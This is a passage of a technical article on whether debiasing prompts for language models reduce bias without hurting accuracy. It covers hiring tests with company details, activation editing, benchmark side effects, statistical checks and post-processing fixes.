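Accuracy fell in all 18 cases. Assigning a role and asking for self-reflection had lowered the score by just 1 point on WinoBias, but here it lowered accuracy by between 6 and 38 points. Causality-based prompting lowered accuracy by 2 points on questions about sexual orientation and by 17 on questions about physical appearance. Hedging is a likely cause.

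A user who tested the role prompt only on pronouns would have seen almost no drop in performance. A clear drop appeared only on questions with longer, more varied answers, and its size depended on which group the question was about.

### Hiring prompts with company details

Karvonen and Marks kept the task fixed and added the kind of background that a real employer would put in a prompt. They took 111 real IT résumés and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

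- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- the warning by Tamkin and colleagues on which Cotta and Maddison based their Illegal prompt;
- a request to check for hidden assumptions;
- a long statement about equal opportunity.

The simple version contained little more than the instruction and the résumé. The realistic version added Meta's name, the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for white candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions.

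| Model | Simple version | With Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 |

With Meta's details in the prompt, all seven models favoured Black candidates. They also favoured women over men, usually by less. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the references to diversity in Meta's text caused the bias, but it was about as large after they deleted those references. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced a bias in the same direction.

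No instruction worked best everywhere. The next table splits the gaps with Meta's details by instruction for the five models with the largest averages.

| Instruction | Mistral Small 24B | Gemma-3 12B | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reminder | 14.4 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |
| Warning by Tamkin and colleagues | 4.1 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 |
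| Long statement on equality | 13.0 | 11.5 | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 |

The legal reminder left the smallest gap on GPT-4o and the largest on Claude Sonnet 4. If a name change alters 10% to 20% of the decisions, each figure has a standard error of 2 or 3 points, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences but is less likely to explain the whole range from 1.3 to 14.9.

Other parts of the prompt also affected the gap. When the models had to give a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the average gap with Meta's details in the prompt was 4 points or less for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When Karvonen and Marks then told the models to accept only candidates in the top 10%, the gaps rose to between 5 and 8 points.

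Reading the model's explanations wouldn't have exposed the problem. Keyword and GPT-4o searches found no mention of race or gender in them. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted "Tamika Williams", describing her government experience as transferable to the private sector. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

Part of the contrast between simple and realistic prompts may come from how the study measured bias. With the simple prompt, Mistral Small 24B accepted 87% of all candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. When the prompt included details about Meta, it accepted 40%, and the gap was 11.6 points (45.5% versus 33.9%), a difference of 0.49 in log odds. Around an acceptance rate of 87%, the same difference would produce a gap of about 5.5 points. The observed gap was 1.9 points, so the high acceptance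 rate masked some of the bias, but the company details seem to have added some too. An employer who plans to interview one applicant in ten should test the prompt at that rate.

The study also had no condition without an anti-bias instruction, so although substantial bias remained, we can't tell whether the instructions reduced it. The résumés have no correct answers, so there is no F1 or accuracy to compare with the bias.

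Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the newest models in these tests, came out in 2025 and are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the gaps could be smaller or larger on current models. The sensitivity to context is the more useful finding because it gives an employer something specific to test.

### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks then edited the models' activations to neutralise race and gender, leaving the anti-bias instructions in the prompt. If v is an activation, the edited version is

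$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \big( \langle v, u_d \rangle - b_d \big)\, u_d$$

Here d is race or gender, u_d is the direction for that attribute, ⟨v, u_d⟩ is how far the activation v lies along that direction, and b_d is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose that, along the race direction, activations for texts about white people average 1 and those for texts about Black people average 3. The midpoint is 2, so an activation at 2.8 moves to 2. The edit applies to every token and layer.

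This was possible only on the four open models. The table shows the results with Meta's details, along with the change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Race gap before and after (points) | Share of candidates accepted before and after | Change on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.10 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.48 |
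| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.71 |

Karvonen and Marks report that editing always brought the bias below 2.5%, but this holds only for averages over the four instructions, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With a single instruction, Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points.

The edit worked on data quite unlike the texts used to develop it. The researchers found the race and gender directions using short texts written by a language model, then tested them on real résumés. They also tried replacing the racial names with membership of a university's alumni network. Without the edit, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B favoured candidates from historically Black universities by 7.6 points on average. With it, the average gap was about 2 points or less on all four models, even though the directions came from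 texts that stated race outright or signalled it through names.

The MMLU scores show that the models kept most of their general knowledge, but MMLU doesn't measure whether they still picked the right candidates. The acceptance rates are a reason for caution. Before editing, Gemma-3 12B accepted 58.6% of Black candidates and 48.3% of white candidates, and afterwards it accepted about 67% of both. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but correcting a bias in favour of Black candidates can't explain why their acceptance rate also rose. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general, and an employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to correct for that.

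The details of the edit also matter. In early trials, a simpler version that set the race and gender components to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Sivakumar and colleagues tried a related approach on Mistral 7B, replacing the output of its most biased attention heads (components that determine which words the model draws on) with an average value. Changing ten heads lowered the selection bias in the model's unprompted word choices from 34.1 to 27.0 and raised accuracy by about 5 points, while changing twenty lowered the bias only to 31.0.

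### Side effects on other attributes

A prompt that names one attribute can affect how a model treats others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, targeted one of four attributes at a time (gender, race, religion or profession) and measured all four. They tested ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on StereoSet. Each item has an opening sentence and three possible continuations. One continuation fits a stereotype, one contradicts it and one is unrelated.

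The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items in which the model finds the stereotypical continuation more likely than its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The language score (LMS) is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these two to the unrelated continuation. A combined score includes both:

$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets a combined score of 72. If debiasing lowers the stereotype score to 55 but also lowers the language score to 80, the combined score is still 72.

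Each of the four methods was run 40 times, once for every pairing of model and target attribute. One method, a debiasing prompt with examples of unbiased statements, lowered the stereotype score for the target attribute in 45% of its runs. The other three changed the models' activations or weights. Across the four methods, the combined score improved significantly on the target attribute in 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly on other attributes in 31.5%. For example, when the target was race, the score fell by an average of 1.7 points for race and 3.2 for profession.

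These pooled figures don't show how often a prompt alone causes side effects. Some of the largest side effects were on religion, for which StereoSet has only 78 usable items, so a single changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. Chand and her co-authors acknowledge that this could exaggerate the changes in score. The models are also small, and the smaller ones tended to lose the most on the language score.

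The wording of the prompts may explain some of the spillover. The gender prompt states that an engineer could be any gender, so it is also about professions. Similarly, a moderator who adds an example about Muslim neighbours could change how the model treats comments about immigration or race, and should measure those again. *When LLMs Imagine People* adds that combinations of attributes also need checking, because attributes that look fair separately can show a strong bias together.

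### Methods that report no loss of accuracy

Some methods have lowered bias with little or no reported loss of accuracy. DeCAP, by Bae and colleagues, matches the instruction to the type of question. They tested it on eight models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. On BBQ, average accuracy rose from 46.9% to 69.8%, and the average bias score fell from 9.7 to 2.1. On UNQOVER, whose questions never contain enough information for an answer, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 80.6%.

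The UNQOVER result can't show that a model kept its abilities, because a model that always answered "unknown" would get 100%. BBQ is more informative once its two kinds of question are separated. The table gives average accuracy over the eight models.

| | Ambiguous questions | Answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 21.3% | 72.6% |
| One fixed instruction | 69.1% | 46.9% |
| DeCAP | 71.9% | 67.7% |

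Accuracy on answerable questions fell for all eight models, by 0.6 to 10.1 points. But the average loss was 4.9 points, compared with 25.7 for the fixed instruction, which is a large improvement for a method that involves no training.

DeCAP's effect on overall accuracy depends on the share of questions that are ambiguous. If that share is s, the gain is 50.6 × s and the loss is 4.9 × (1 − s), so DeCAP raises accuracy when s is above about 9%. The fixed instruction raises it only when s is above about 35%. With no ambiguous questions, even DeCAP would lower accuracy, assuming a loss similar to the one on BBQ.

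Wording also had little effect on DeCAP. Bae and colleagues tried three question templates, and average accuracy on BBQ stayed between 68.9% and 69.8%.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Based Question Answering*, report better fairness without a loss of accuracy on BBQ and a second bias benchmark, using models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their method, causal front-door prompting, changes the model's reasoning:

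1. The model answers the same question several times with written reasoning, and a program groups similar lines of reasoning.
2. For each group, the program finds training examples in which similar reasoning led to a biased answer, paired with a corrected version.
3. The model answers the question again with those examples in the prompt.
4. The program averages the answers, weighting each group by its share of the original reasoning.

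As a formula, with q for the question and c for a line of reasoning:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid do(q)) = \sum_c P(c \mid q)\; P(\text{answer} \mid do(c))$$

"Do" means setting something by intervention instead of observing it. Suppose the question is which of two receptionists stole from a shop, and the text doesn't say. In 60% of the samples the model notes the lack of evidence, and in 40% it relies on a stereotype. If the examples make it answer "unknown" 95% of the time in the first set of samples and 70% in the second, the probability of "unknown" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 85%.

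The causal theory behind this makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning, and that biases from training don't affect that reasoning directly. Both are doubtful, because Karvonen and Marks found biased decisions whose written reasons never mentioned race or gender, and stereotyped reasoning presumably comes from the training data. The method could still work well in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from its reported results rather than the theory. The method also isn't zero-shot, because it uses examples from a training set.

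The evidence for DeCAP and for front-door prompting comes from only two benchmarks each, all of them bias tests in which a stereotyped answer often counts as an error. We can also predict very little about a third benchmark from two, because the multiplier in the formula for a prediction interval is 12.7 with two tasks, compared with 2.6 with six.

The same overlap between bias and error appears in *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (Salemi, Krishnan and Purohit, 2026), which reports less bias and better zero-shot classification of tweets about disasters. Bias in this paper means giving too much or too little weight to the writer's goals or to the situation, so correcting it should make the labels more accurate. It does not involve race, gender or any other protected attribute.

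Salemi and colleagues have the model write some background before it classifies a tweet, then add that background to the prompt as a hint. They chose a different hint for each of their two tasks, based on what they thought the model was overlooking. The model describes the writer's goal when deciding whether someone is offering or seeking help, and summarises the message when identifying the tweet's theme, such as damaged infrastructure or volunteering. In one example, a user shares a link for people whose horses need shelter from a wildfire. Llama 3 labels this a request for help when it uses ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but correctly labels it an offer after describing the user's goal.

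## The argument that unreliable zero-shot fairness methods are unsafe to deploy

Cotta and Maddison concluded from the size and spread of the F1 losses that fairness instructions are "unreliable to use at test time in a zero-shot manner". They did not call the instructions unsafe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in Communications of the ACM that reliability and safety are separate properties and sometimes conflict. A gun that always fires is safe in an empty desert but dangerous in a crowded mall. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe there but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

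To get from "unreliable" to "unsafe", the argument has to add something about the setting and about what the user knows. A reasonable version has five premises:

1. A zero-shot user has no labelled examples, and so can't see what the prompt does to the model's performance.
2. The prompt's effects on bias and F1 vary from task to task and can even change direction.
3. An average over earlier tasks is therefore a poor guide to the next one.
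4. People whom the prompt harms on one task get nothing from its gains on another.
5. A debiasing prompt can convince people that they have dealt with bias, so they skip better checks.

If all five hold, a user who deploys the prompt takes a risk with other people's interests without knowing how large it is. "Unsafe" is a fair word for that, though it fits the decision to deploy the prompt unchecked better than the prompt itself.

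### What a user can see without labels

Even without labels, the moderator can find an upper limit on the accuracy lost by running the model on a few thousand old comments, with and without the prompt, and counting the answers that change. When there are only two labels, each changed answer is either a new mistake or a corrected one, so accuracy can't fall by more than the share of answers that changed. If the prompt changes 1% of the answers, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

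That limit is less reassuring when one label is rare. On a forum with 10,000 comments, 800 of them toxic, a 1% change affects 100 comments. If those are all toxic comments that the model used to catch and now misses, it misses an additional eighth of the toxic comments.

The moderator can also swap the religion in each comment and compare the answers. This requires no labels, but it does require a baseline, because models also react to neutral rewording. *Compared to What?*, by Yang and colleagues, makes this point and repeats Q-Pain, a study that had found racial disparities in language models' recommendations for treating pain. In four of the five cases where changing the demographic had a significant effect, neutral rewording did too. The paper also found that comparing the model's probabilities was much more sensitive than counting changed answers. The moderator can make that comparison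 if the API (the interface through which customers send requests to a model) returns probabilities.

So without labels, the moderator can find out how much a prompt changes the model's answers and whether the model still reacts to religion, but not whether the new answers are better or worse than the old ones. The first premise is therefore right about performance but only partly right about bias.

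### Is the variation real?

Some of the reversals from task to task are probably noise. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warn in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* that when an experiment is too small, even its statistically significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect and can get its direction wrong. One popular language benchmark they examined has 147 test examples. They estimated that an improvement over the best system must exceed 5 points to be reliably detected on that benchmark, but the average reported improvement was 1.7 points. Cotta and Maddison's bias scores have the same problem.

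Noise can't explain everything, though. In *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tried three prompting methods on BBQ, including one that asked the model to reflect on its answer and try again. On questions whose answers were in the text, this method raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 44.0% to 55.1% but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 89.1% to 64.7%. BBQ has tens of thousands of questions, so shifts this large are not sampling error. However, these are differences between models, and the evidence for real differences between tasks comes mainly from the few-shot methods that Li and colleagues tested.

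The objection about noise is also less reassuring for the moderator than it seems. If earlier tests were too small to show what a prompt does, the claim that it often does harm is weaker, but so is any claim that it helps, and the moderator still doesn't know what it will do on the forum.

The premise about averages depends on how much the effects vary across tasks. With only a handful of datasets, the prediction intervals for a new task run from large losses to large gains, so an average is nearly useless. An average would be more useful for a method that researchers had tested on fifty varied tasks, with small effects on all of them, but no debiasing prompt has a record like that yet.

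### The comparison with doing nothing

The model is also biased without the debiasing prompt. A moderator who rejects every fix with an uncertain effect keeps that bias, so the fair comparison is between the expected harm with the prompt and without it.

The six instructions still compare badly with doing nothing. They raised the SI-bias slightly more often than they lowered it, and they tended to lower F1. A user who knows nothing else about the task therefore has some reason to expect more mistakes and no reason to expect less bias. OOC usually lowered bias with little average loss in F1, so the same user would probably be right to prefer it to doing nothing.

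If the forum already uses the model, the alternative to the prompt is the same model without it. But if the owner is willing to launch automatic moderation only because the prompt seems to have made it fair, the alternative is human moderators, and the prompt has to be good enough to justify using the model at all.

### Who bears the losses

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) offers a useful comparison for the premise that gains don't compensate for losses. Connecticut gave a written exam to employees who wanted permanent jobs as welfare supervisors. The pass rate was 54% for Black candidates and 80% for white candidates. The state then promoted 22.9% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of all the white candidates, and argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. It held that the law protected individual employees,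 so promoting other Black candidates was no defence against claims by those who had failed the exam. The state could still defend the exam by showing that it measured skills the job required.

The parallel is loose because the case concerned discrimination within one employer's promotion process, whereas a debiasing prompt may lower accuracy on unrelated tasks, possibly equally for every group. The moral point applies better than the legal one. A person whose harmless comment is removed gains nothing when the same prompt improves a shop's reviews page. But gains and losses can balance out when they fall on the same people, as they might on a forum where the same members use several boards.

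Errors are also tolerable in many uses. If a shop uses a model to put helpful reviews at the top of a page, a few more misplaced reviews do little harm, and the shop can remove the prompt the next day. As with Leveson's gun in the desert, the prompt is unreliable but its use is safe. The argument therefore needs to add to its five premises the condition that the mistakes are serious and hard to notice or undo.

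### False assurance

Yang, Zhan and colleagues also found a clear case of a prompt that looks much better than it is. They added a short phrase about bias to the prompt of Mistral 7B and got these results on BBQ:

| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Bias score, ambiguous questions | 3.00 | 0.15 |
| Bias score, answerable questions | 4.69 | 3.10 |
| Correct answers, ambiguous questions | 35.9% | 90.0% |
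| Correct answers, answerable questions | 77.3% | 17.1% |
| "Unknown" on answerable questions | 13.4% | 77.1% |

Both bias scores improved, but the phrase left the model unable to answer most of the questions it used to get right. Anyone who looked only at the bias scores would approve the phrase. Yang, Zhan and colleagues call this kind of progress "false prosperity".

Asking the model to check itself wouldn't have been a good substitute for testing. When Llama 2 7B was shown answers that the text fully supported and asked whether they were biased, it answered yes more than 90% of the time.

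These results show that a prompt can create a false impression, but not that organisations then do fewer checks. None of the experiments on debiasing prompts discussed so far observed what organisations do. The premise that they check less is plausible, but it is the least well supported of the five. The argument can survive without it, because a user who has no labels doesn't know the prompt's effect, whether or not the prompt is reassuring.

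### Newer models

All of these models are old, and newer ones may follow instructions better. That would probably reduce some errors, such as answering "unknown" when the answer is in the text. But it wouldn't settle what "unbiased" means for a given task, and a model that follows a badly chosen instruction more closely may do worse.

The evidence so far doesn't show that the problem has gone away. Sivakumar and colleagues found no debiasing prompt that worked consistently across models. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that models often look unbiased under one wording of a question and biased under another, and that existing debiasing prompts reduce bias without fixing this inconsistency. For the moderator, this could mean that a prompt works when the model is asked whether a comment is toxic but fails when it is asked whether the comment is acceptable. But the main tests in *DeFrame* used models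 with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. A user can test whether a current model handles a particular instruction well, and doing so takes less effort than it might seem.

### The argument applies to OOC as well

An OOC user has no labels either, and has to judge whether the method's assumptions hold. Cotta and Maddison think the strongest assumption is that the model can write a realistic version of the text with a different attribute, since training data rarely contain two versions of the same text. Their warning about very sensitive areas, such as public policy, applies to OOC itself.

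OOC's better record makes a bad result less likely, but a hospital that gets one still won't see it. If an instruction is unsafe for reading patients' notes because its effect is unknown, then so is OOC. The argument therefore supports requiring a check of any of these methods on the task itself before deploying it where mistakes are serious.

### How many cases a check takes

Suppose the moderator wants to know whether a prompt lowers accuracy by 0.05. The natural method is to run the same comments with and without the prompt and compare the changes in each direction, which is known as McNemar's test. Comments that the model gets right both times, or wrong both times, don't help to show which prompt is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest effect such a test can reliably detect. Solved for the number of cases, it becomes

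$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2 \; d}{\delta^2} = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 370$$

Here δ is the loss to detect and d is the share of answers that change, which is 15% in this example. The value 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a loss of size δ. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly more exact version of the formula, which gives 365 cases. With 200 cases, the chance of detecting the loss would be about 58%.

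The requirement changes quickly with the size of the loss and with the share of answers that change:

| Loss to detect | Share of answers that change | Cases needed | Changed answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 15% | 90 | 14 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 250 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 15% | 370 | 56 |
| 0.05 | 30% | 740 | 220 |
| 0.03 | 15% | 1,030 | 155 |

The last column matters most to someone with little time. A change in accuracy depends only on the answers that change, so the moderator can run both prompts on 370 unlabelled comments and label only the 56 or so where the answers differ. If the debiasing prompt lowers accuracy by 0.05, about two thirds of those changes will be for the worse. The formula is rough when very few answers change, as in the first row.

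Standard calculators can understate how many cases a comparison needs. In Kotawala's worked example, comparing 65% with 60% accuracy takes 1,028 cases, but three of five common formulas and tools gave 515 after the user applied the usual correction for testing both systems on the same questions.

Failing to find a loss doesn't show that there is none. With 370 comments and 15% of answers changed, the test detects a loss if the prompt adds at least 13 more mistakes than it corrects. To rule out a loss of 0.05 with the same confidence, that net increase must be no more than 6. A net increase of 7 to 12 is inconclusive. If the prompt had no true effect on accuracy, the test would rule out a 0.05 loss about 80% of the time.

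These figures are for accuracy, and macro F1 requires a larger sample when one label is rare. Suppose the moderator wants to detect a 10-point drop in the share of toxic comments that the model catches, and 15% of the answers on toxic comments change. The moderator would need about 90 toxic comments. If 8% of comments are toxic, getting that many takes a random sample of nearly 1,200.

Checking for bias can take even more data. If the model flags about 20% of harmless comments, reliably detecting a 10-point gap between two religions, in either direction, takes about 250 harmless comments about each. Tests that swap an attribute can also need many examples. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for fairness tests that researchers fix in advance, uses 50 pairs of prompts to check whether a model refuses one side more often. Its power analysis shows that this detects only strong asymmetries. To detect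 a three-to-one imbalance, it would need about 30 of the pairs to get different treatment. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used 766 to 2,500 pairs per concept to look for biases that averaged 3.4 percentage points, and a third of the 52 biases it reports still had confidence intervals that included zero.

Once the moderator has done such a check, the use is no longer zero-shot in the sense relevant to the argument. The model still sees no labelled examples, but the person who decides whether to deploy it has evidence from the task. The first premise then no longer applies, and the variation across other tasks matters much less.

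### Other fixes for someone with only API access

A user who has collected a few hundred labels can do more with them than test a prompt. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, developed a method that works on a closed model's outputs. They point out that when a debiasing prompt fails, the user has no way to improve it except trial and error. Their method replaces the wording of an instruction with a rule that a program fits to data:

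1. The user asks the model how likely each label is, and in separate prompts how likely each group is. For comments, this means asking whether the comment is toxic and whether it mentions each of five religions.
2. The user collects the log probabilities of the possible answers.
3. On labelled examples, a program adjusts these to match how often each label and group really occur.
4. A conventional fairness algorithm uses the adjusted probabilities to train a small classifier, which makes the final decision.

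The last step can be as simple as a weighted sum. Suppose the model wrongly flags too many harmless comments about Muslims. The program might learn this rule:

$$\text{flag if} \quad P(\text{toxic}) - 0.3 \times P(\text{harmless and about Muslims}) > 0.5$$

This raises the threshold for flagging a comment that is certainly about Muslims from 0.50 to about 0.62. The threshold for comments about Christians stays at 0.50. The program sets the weight, 0.3 in this invented example, so that the false alarm rates match.

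Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models, and it achieved good trade-offs between accuracy and fairness throughout. On Adult with the two Llama models, it beat classifiers trained on the original data or on the models' internal representations when there were fewer than 1,000 training examples. It learns from only four numbers on that dataset, compared with 97 features in the original data, so it needs fewer examples but also stops improving sooner. With 2,000 examples, it still beat classifiers trained on the internal representations.

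Each example needs both the correct label and the group, and a random sample may contain too few examples from small groups. If 5% of comments mention Muslims and 8% of those are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 contains about four toxic comments about Muslims. The method also equalises rates between groups rather than the treatment of individuals, so the rule above can give different decisions to two comments that have the same probability of toxicity and differ only in the religion named. That may be acceptable for comments if it corrects a bias in the model's probabilities, but in decisions about people, a separate threshold for each group may itself be unlawful.

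Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, offer a fix meant to work on new tasks without further training. The language model writes out its reasoning several times, a second model scores each attempt for fairness, and the final decision gives less weight to attempts with low scores. They report that this improved fairness without lowering accuracy on tasks that included predicting reoffending and moderating social media. But this method can miss biases that the reasoning doesn't reveal, like those in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks.

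| Method | What the API has to return | Labelled data from the task | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing instruction | Answers | Only for the check | Unpredictable effects |
| OOC | Answers | Only for the check | Up to ten calls per text; the rewriter may miss references to the attribute |
| Fairness reward model | Several samples of written reasoning | Only for the check | May miss bias that the reasoning doesn't show |
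| Post-processing | Log probabilities | Hundreds to thousands of cases with label and group, plus the check | Can treat individuals differently by group |

Post-processing needs the most data, but it is the only one of the four that uses labels to correct the model as well as test it. If only 50 or 60 labels are available, OOC with a check on the changed answers is a more realistic choice.

### Why the measure that chose a fix can't also judge it

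A user who tries several fixes and keeps the best one has to test it on new cases, because picking the best result favours fixes that did well by chance. Picking the largest loss likewise favours those that did badly by chance.

New cases solve only part of the problem, because the measure itself may be misleading. Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, studied this with climate change messages that language models had written for different audiences, including 660 pairs for men and women and 1,980 pairs for different age groups. One model rewrote messages to reduce the differences within each pair, and a second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated how differently the two messages were framed. In the main experiment, a rewrite counted as acceptable only if DeepSeek's rating improved. This rule guaranteed that DeepSeek's average rating would improve, even if DeepSeek assigned its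 ratings at random.

Islam therefore had another model, Gemma 4, rate the finished pairs without telling it which ones had changed. When the rewriter always edited the message with the less forceful language, Gemma's ratings improved significantly on three of four measures. The gains were only 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam doesn't claim that a reader would notice them.

The results were worse when the edits targeted a simple formula that scores each message for agency, certainty and commands. The edits aimed to bring the two scores in a pair closer together, and rule-based changes to the wording cut the average gap between messages for men and women from 0.73 to 0.31. Yet Gemma rated the messages as more different than before, and so did a third model, Olmo 3.1, which had no part in the editing. The same happened with messages for different age groups, and with two other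 ways of editing to the same target.

These independent ratings aren't ground truth either. Gemma and Olmo gave the same rating to between 25% and 69% of pairs, depending on the measure, and one human annotator's ratings correlated only weakly to modestly with the models'. The study covers persuasive messages rather than classification, but the same mistake is easy to make with classifiers. A search for the prompt with the lowest SI-bias could select one that makes the model label every comment harmless, and only a measure not used in the search, such as macro F1, would reveal the problem.
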